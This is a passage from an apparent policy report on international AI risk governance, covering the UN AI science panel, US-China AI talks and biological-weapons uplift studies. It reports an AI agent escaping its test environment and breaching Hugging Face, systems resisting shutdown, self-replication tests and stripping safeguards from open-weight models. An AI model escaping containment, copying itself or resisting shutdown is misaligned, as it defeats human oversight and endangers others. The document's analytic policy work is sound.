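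A panel member's listed country is a weak guide to what that country's government thinks. The panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but she was working at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Her membership is a sign of the panel's breadth, but it doesn't show what Iranian officials think.

The two reports agree partly because the second relies on the first, so the similarities between their findings are also less significant than they seem. Besides Bengio and Heidari, at least three members of the UN panel had worked on the International AI Safety Report as advisers or nominees. The panel cites the 2026 edition repeatedly, including for one of its central ideas, that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a risk it may be too late to act.

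### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. When it met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

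The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and preferred to work with like-minded countries. She said it was also unhappy with the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

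All of these objections are about who should assess and govern AI, not whether a particular risk exists, and the panel had not yet written anything to dispute. The fear of regulation is poorly founded in the panel's case, since the panel has no power to make rules. It is somewhat more reasonable in the case of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where the panel presents its work, because governments can use that meeting to prepare common positions.

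The American position seems to have hardened over the winter. The February objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate applied equally in August, but the United States let the AI resolution pass then without asking for a vote. It could have asked for one, as it did at the same meeting for a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. The UN reported at the time that the United States cast the only vote against that text. Letting the AI resolution pass did not necessarily signal support, since governments often let a text through because they do not think it worth opposing.

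The governments in favour wanted different things from the panel. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for a fair part in governing AI and regretted that a vote had been held. In its full statement, the Group of 77 (2026) also insisted that members be chosen transparently and on merit, much as the United States had, but welcomed the resulting list.

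Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. This is a weakness in the panel's design, because a member who formally serves in a personal capacity may still depend on an employer that answers to a government. The UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

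The 117 governments that voted for the panel therefore supported having such a body and appointing these 40 people to it. They did not approve a list of risks, because the vote did not include one.

### Why the UN panel cannot study military AI

The panel's report does not cover autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI because, as section 4.2 explains, resolution 79/325 limits the panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The panel infers that it must also leave out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military. The report does discuss malicious use of these technologies by non-state actors, and lists this among the subjects on which the evidence is still too limited for firm conclusions.

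The boundary depends on who uses a model rather than what it can do. The panel could study a terrorist group's use of AI to design a pathogen, but not an army's use of the same model to design the same pathogen. A state programme like the one the Soviet Union ran in secret would be outside the panel's mandate, although a state has far more money, staff and laboratories than any terrorist group.

The panel could perhaps have read its mandate less strictly. The resolution rules out work on AI "for military purposes" but does not mention chemical or biological weapons. Scientists could test whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent and report the result without discussing military use, even though soldiers as well as terrorists could use that capability.

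The limit became stricter as diplomats negotiated the resolution. The UN's second draft (June 2025) used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel. In the third draft (also June 2025), the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military uses. The fourth draft (July 2025) extended the limit to everything the panel and the Global Dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted this version. The drafts show that negotiators cared about the point, but not which governments pressed it or why.

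The 2024 compact was already confined to civilian matters, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in the separate Geneva talks, so the exclusion of military AI does not show that states could not agree about it. It does mean that diplomats in Geneva cannot ask the UN's own scientists to assess the technology. The International AI Safety Report does not fill this gap, since neither edition has a section on military AI.

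The next table sets the three reports against the seven categories of risk.

| Risk | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section | Under security |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Own section | Non-state actors only |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Own section | Own section | Under security |
| Military AI | No section | No section | Outside the mandate |
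| Mass surveillance | Section on privacy | No section | Under human rights |
| Disinformation | Section on public opinion | Section on influence | Under human rights |
| Power concentration | Section on market concentration | No section | Under human rights |

All three reports cover loss of control, cyberattack, terrorist use of biology and chemistry, and some form of manipulation. Coverage of surveillance and power concentration varies with the scope each group of writers chose or was given.

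### What agreement among experts is worth

The reports are good evidence that specialists from rival states can work from the same list of risks and agree on what a model can do, even if their political systems differ. A Chinese nominee advised on both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Chinese, American and Russian experts served on the panel that produced the UN report. Negotiators can start from a text that no single government wrote.

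On the three levels used here, however, the reports do not reach even recognition, because no government adopted them. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This makes it hard for them to deny later that they accepted its findings, but it also lets diplomats weaken sentences they dislike. Bengio's writers and the UN panel prevented this by keeping governments away from the text, which also left governments free to ignore the reports.

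The United States is the clearest example of experts acting separately from their government. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on a panel that their government voted against. That vote did not mean the US government saw no dangers worth discussing, since seven months later it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents.

Governments have reacted cautiously to the UN report so far. When Bengio and Ressa's panel presented it at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the White House adviser sent by the United States spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline, which a government can support without accepting any particular finding.

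The next opportunity comes in New York in May 2027, when the panel will present its second report. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of that meeting are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. If governments included some of the panel's findings in a text setting out those understandings, they would be recognising those risks themselves. The text still could not mention military AI, because the resolution limits both the Dialogue and the panel to civilian AI.

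## Loss of control and autonomous replication

Loss of control is probably the easiest risk to include in such a text. An AI system that nobody could stop would be useless to the country that built it and could harm that country as easily as any other. The risk therefore resembles the shared-accident example, in which two rivals are both better off if both install a safeguard. Analysts made the same point in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), though they disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is.

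No government wants to lose control of AI, but many want the abilities that make AI agents useful, such as working for hours without supervision, using tools and finding ways around obstacles. An agent would need the same abilities to escape its operators. States can therefore agree on preventing loss of control and still disagree about how much to limit agents' autonomy.

### The breach of Hugging Face

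In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, that OpenAI did not notice it for days, and that the FBI became involved. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

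The breach did no significant damage but drew a considerable political reaction. The article *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other AI companies and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence".

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow when an AI system has a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said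 that all three conditions had come together in "a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel offers two explanations. The default one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more worrying one is that today's training may produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Companies can prevent a repeat with stronger test environments if the first explanation is enough, but if the second is also true, a stronger environment may work only until an agent understands it well enough to plan around it.

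In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. This seems a fair reading of a single incident. The panel defines loss of control by whether humans can *reliably* control a system. Humans did stop the agents in July, though late, and the panel concludes that this gives no assurance about more capable agents.

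The most important finding for governments may be that a local failure could spread across borders, which makes AI safety a matter of collective security as well as of how companies manage themselves. The July breach did not test this, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. Nobody yet knows how the United States or China would react to an escaped agent from the other country in its networks.

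### Tests of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication requires more than breaking into another company's systems. The AI must also obtain computing power, copy its own parameters to the new machines, start the copy and keep it running. A frontier model would have to move very large files to expensive servers without anyone noticing the traffic or the bill.

The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks in 20 groups published in April 2025. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computing power and copy parameters out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute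 concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication. By December 2025, it was reporting that success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

These percentages do not give the chance that a model could complete the whole process. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Its chance would be higher if it could retry after a failure, though a failure that attracted attention might prevent another attempt.

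In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves without human help, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. But the researchers had told the systems to replicate and had given them access to their own files, so the systems did not have to get past any serious security. The experiment is good evidence that copying a model is easy once an agent has its parameters, but weak evidence that a frontier model could obtain those parameters.

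Both groups measured what models can do when asked, not whether a model would try to replicate on its own initiative, which is harder to establish. According to Rudaw, the UN panel's July 2026 report found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The breach of Hugging Face later that month added evidence from outside a test environment about some of the skills that replication requires, though not about replication itself.

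### What governments have put in writing

The broadest official recognition of these risks came before these incidents. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that AI might cause harm through problems of control. The signatories included the United States, China and India, as well as developing countries such as Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers went further and said that severe risks could come from a model's ability to evade human oversight, including by replicating without human approval. The United States and India supported the Seoul statement, but China did not sign it.

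The ministers in Seoul also hoped to propose thresholds, levels of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards, in time for the next summit in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

China's domestic guidance is more explicit about loss of control than anything it has signed. The 2024 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power over humans. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a basic principle and linked the risk to human survival. However, the framework carries no penalties, and Chinese regulators have much more experience enforcing rules on content.

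The EU has turned concern about loss of control into duties for companies. The AI Act mentions models that copy themselves, and the Code of Practice makes loss of control one of four risks that participating developers must always assess, alongside weapons assistance, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Of the positions described here, the EU's comes closest to verification, although it involves a regulator checking companies under EU law rather than one state checking another.

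The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats the subject as an engineering problem. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. The plan proposes research into interpretability and control, but no limits on how autonomous a model may be.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, although the government preferred to rely on existing laws for now. Russia did not attend the Bletchley summit, but its voluntary 2021 code of AI ethics, which companies signed with government support, encourages cooperation against possible threats from "strong" AI and discusses self-improving systems. Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about loss of control, and they have mostly recognised the risk by endorsing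 texts that others drafted. Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than any of these governments by jointly proposing a red line against systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval.

### From Beijing to New York

The United States and China had to restart their official talks on AI almost from scratch. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the last meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The two countries then held no official talks on AI for two years.

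Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) noted that this confirmed what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said. The breach of Hugging Face came two months after the agreement, and an essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, cites it as a reason why communication had become even more vital.

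Each side had some reason to doubt the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators suggested Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. That explanation does not fit the dates well, since Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue in May. The Tsinghua essay instead criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

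*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

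China's commerce ministry presented the meeting differently, saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the exchange within those consultations. One advantage of this arrangement is that the officials already meet often, but they also negotiate tariffs, so either side could use safety talks as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute.

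### Two accounts of the September summit

At the opening of his visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump had recently told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reported. The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

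The White House published the US account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published China's the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' passages on AI, which are almost identical. The Chinese embassy had published a separate account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes.

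| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
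| Misuse | Not in the passage on the dialogue | "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (embassy account only) |
| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue | "AI must be kept under human control" (embassy account only) |

Only the sentence on human control directly concerns this risk, and it appears in neither China's list of eight outcomes nor the American passage. Beijing published it as something the leaders discussed, not something the two sides had agreed on. The promise in both countries' texts is to exchange views on risks and set up a channel for incidents, without specifying which risks or incidents.

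Despite the omission, Washington seems to support human control. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His wording is close to China's, and he is the official in charge of the talks. The two governments could probably write a joint sentence on human control easily, but they have not yet done so.

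### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. A few days earlier the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). At the meeting Xi urged the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI and to keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Bessent's later statement about human involvement in military decisions also came from this meeting.

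Trump rejected AI rules in a different setting, a session with the other APEC leaders, and reports of his wording differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), in Turkish, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If IANS is right, Trump rejected strict rules of any kind, including American ones, but if Anadolu is right, he was objecting to international rules.

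In both versions Trump also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology, so binding global limits seem out of the question for now. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that leaders had to be very careful in managing them. A hotline or an exchange of testing methods would be compatible with these statements, because neither would restrict what companies can build.

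The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but there is no public sign that it took place. On 8 October, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date, and the ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

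The governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported beforehand that talks on superintelligence would take place there. But an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran could hardly have covered testing methods in detail. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which also came out of the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, Ng reports. The leaders' next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

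### How far the agreement goes

Many states recognize loss of control as a risk, but the clearest text that both the United States and China have joined is still the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed under Biden. The September promise does not mention any particular risk, and the two governments made their 2026 statements on human control separately. Recognition of autonomous replication is narrower, because China treats it as a risk in its domestic guidance but did not sign the Seoul statement.

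Lonergan observes that the dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification. The channel is also mostly an intention. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology has developed a scale of warning levels that runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. If officials agreed on a similar scale, they could decide in advance which level requires a call.

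A channel also depends on governments knowing what is happening inside their own companies. OpenAI did not detect the July attack for days and confirmed its role only ten days after the attack began. An American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report in the first days, when a warning is most useful. The institute found a similar weakness in two 2025 exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI company. Existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities. Asia Society concludes more broadly that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

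The most promising next step is modest technical exchange, which people on both sides support. Bessent wants to exchange methods of testing models before release. According to aisafetychina's summary, a Chinese specialist calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and communication about incidents. None of these measures would let one country check the other's laboratories.

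### Party control, racing and scepticism

However, the two governments may not mean the same thing by "human control". Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI risk as a threat to the regime and the party as well as to international security. A Chinese official could therefore say that a chatbot that criticises the party is out of control, even if its operators can switch it off. The UN panel's definition does not settle this, because it requires humans to be able to stop a system without specifying which humans.

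The difference matters less in extreme cases. An agent that copies itself across foreign servers is beyond the control of the party, the US government and the company that built it. A promise to report such an event, or to ensure that operators can shut an agent down, would mean much the same in Washington and Beijing. It would not protect anyone from the separate risk of a government that controls its AI perfectly and uses it to oppress people.

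Another objection is that competition rewards whoever cuts corners. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the value China and the United States place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Competition from Chinese firms also makes caution harder for American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

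That same month also provides the best evidence for a reply, which is that fear of an accident can outweigh the race for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work without any treaty, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". But the companies can reverse these decisions at any time, and Amodei's warning implies that a narrower lead would make caution harder. The reply is therefore stronger for safeguards that require little sacrifice, such as a secure test environment, than for long pauses.

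Some officials also consider the danger exaggerated. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. One safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%, while other experts consider such scenarios remote. The UN panel did not give a probability.

A government can want a warning when a foreign agent gets into a hospital's network without accepting the 10% figure. Trump agreed to the incident channel while remaining sceptical of the larger threat and reluctant to add guardrails. Scepticism matters more when a safeguard is burdensome. The September measures put almost no burden on American and Chinese developers, so they are weak evidence of what either government would give up.

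## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Almost every state has formally renounced biological and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to ban terrorists and other non-state actors from making or acquiring such weapons. Officials discussing AI help for terrorists therefore do not have to bargain over weapons that any government openly wants to keep.

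States also have a selfish reason to cooperate, since a contagious disease released in one country could soon reach its rivals. A chemical attack would not spread like this, but governments still fear one at home. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having money and trained scientists. AI could give such groups the skill they have lacked.

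The treaties are older than chatbots but still cover weapons made with a chatbot's help. The 1972 convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies whether a scientist or a model designed the pathogen. The 1993 convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, including any invented since. But neither the treaties nor resolution 1540 mentions AI or specifies what a company's model may explain about making these weapons.

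### What the uplift experiments found

Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group given AI with a group given only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

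Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all this evidence, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a little or not at all, but a fivefold effect looks unlikely for those models and users.

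AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models alone often scored even higher, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. The physical work probably explains much of the difference between this study and the laboratory trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

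Some specialists think that safety assessments put too much weight on such hands-on skill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is a good reason not to assume that amateurs will fail, but one success does not show how often they succeed, and keeping a virus alive requires different skills from making explosives.

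The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each separately. Hong and colleagues did not set out to test that combination.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for bioengineered agents. It added that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". It is therefore clearer that AI increases the risk than by how much. Because a pandemic could kill millions, this is enough to justify cheap precautions, but governments can still reasonably disagree about expensive ones.

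### What Beijing, Brussels and Washington have written down

The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second edition said extremists and terrorists might exploit this weapons knowledge. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reported a third edition and a separate warning from China's AI regulator about the risks of combining AI with biology. An earlier central government white paper mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the government may have singled out chemistry to draw attention to its leading role in a workshop on AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

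The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to assess whether a model would make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack much easier or much worse. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, so publishing the weights of such a model does not remove the duty to assess it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements with the major AI laboratories to examine models before release. The agreements cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on how AI models respond to would-be terrorists. The 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan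 bill to make screening compulsory. Unlike safeguards inside a model, screening works whichever model the attacker used.

### Trump's proposal to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the biological weapons ban, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He planned to meet other leaders about it, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). The announcement surprised diplomats because in 2001 the United States had refused to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

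AI could plausibly help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention by searching scientific publications for signs of a hidden programme, or by comparing the voluntary reports that members file each year. But governments would still have to decide what information to hand over, who would run the software and what would happen after an alarm. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. If the United States supplied the system, Russia and China would also have to trust American software to assess their compliance.

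Little seems to have come of Trump's AI proposal. His speech spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. In December 2025 Fluegel saw no further action and urged diplomats to use the speech as a political opening before the White House lost interest. When the treaty's members met in Geneva in August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in a text on verification. The daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) do not mention the AI proposal.

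### A biological ban without inspectors

That meeting was part of a four-year effort to strengthen the biological treaty, which still has no verification system. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group, which decides by consensus. By late August its delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, but no government is committed to any paragraph unless the whole report is adopted. The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

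Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not start any inspections. Delegates were mostly negotiating a list of verification subjects for another working group to discuss, and they had not settled whether any future arrangement could be legally binding. The draft would also create a body to advise members on science. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, held talks on the body's design during the August session. Such a body could be useful for AI because it could examine state weapons programmes, which the UN's AI panel is not allowed to do.

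One technical obstacle, Fluegel explains, is that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so a visiting inspector cannot immediately tell which one a facility is making. AI models make this worse because a government could consult one in private, leaving nothing unusual for inspectors to find.

Suspicion is the other obstacle. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity in 2022 and took the charge to the UN Security Council, which rejected it, according to an Arms Control Association article reposted on Longterm Wiki. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes and raised doubts about China's research. In Geneva, Russia wanted members to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad, obviously meaning American ones. The mistrust extends to harmless texts.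 The American delegation wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China promotes, while China would not accept wording weaker than "acknowledge".

Many developing countries care about the treaty's promise of access to biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events describes a decades-long dispute in which importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. Governments are now having much the same argument about AI models.

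### How often Chinese and American models refuse

Developers train closed models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters on their own servers to check questions and answers. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, and with some effort they can remove the trained refusals too.

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares how often 52 models refuse dangerous questions while their safeguards are still in place. It uses 542 questions written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The best open-weight model was American, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, which refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6,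 from China's Moonshot AI, were in a low-scoring group with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but so were Meta's Llama 3.3 and some older closed American models. The strictest closed models refused almost everything they should have.

Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, so caution did not make the models much less useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Beam, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions and was only slightly less willing than other models to answer the harmless ones.

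A US government test of GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also tested the American models with their companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of through Z.ai's service. This makes the comparison between the two countries' companies uneven, though it realistically reflects what an attacker could obtain.

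Other evaluators used different questions and got different numbers. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Concordia AI tests models from 15 developers for risks that include biological and chemical ones. In 2025 it found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Washington has an obvious interest in American models ranking highest, so it matters that Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, also put two American families on top.

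Nationality and openness do not fully explain which models refuse dangerous requests. *Guardrails Under Test* compared 27 models on requests related to terrorism, most of them not about biology. Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic's Claude did best, with China's MiniMax close behind. But the test also included two models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. An open-weight model's refusal score is therefore a much better guide to casual misuse than to misuse by a determined group, which could remove the safeguards.

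Scores for closed models can change too. SecureBio found that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added filters, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict. A company can fix a weakness in a closed model for every user, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

### The case for open models

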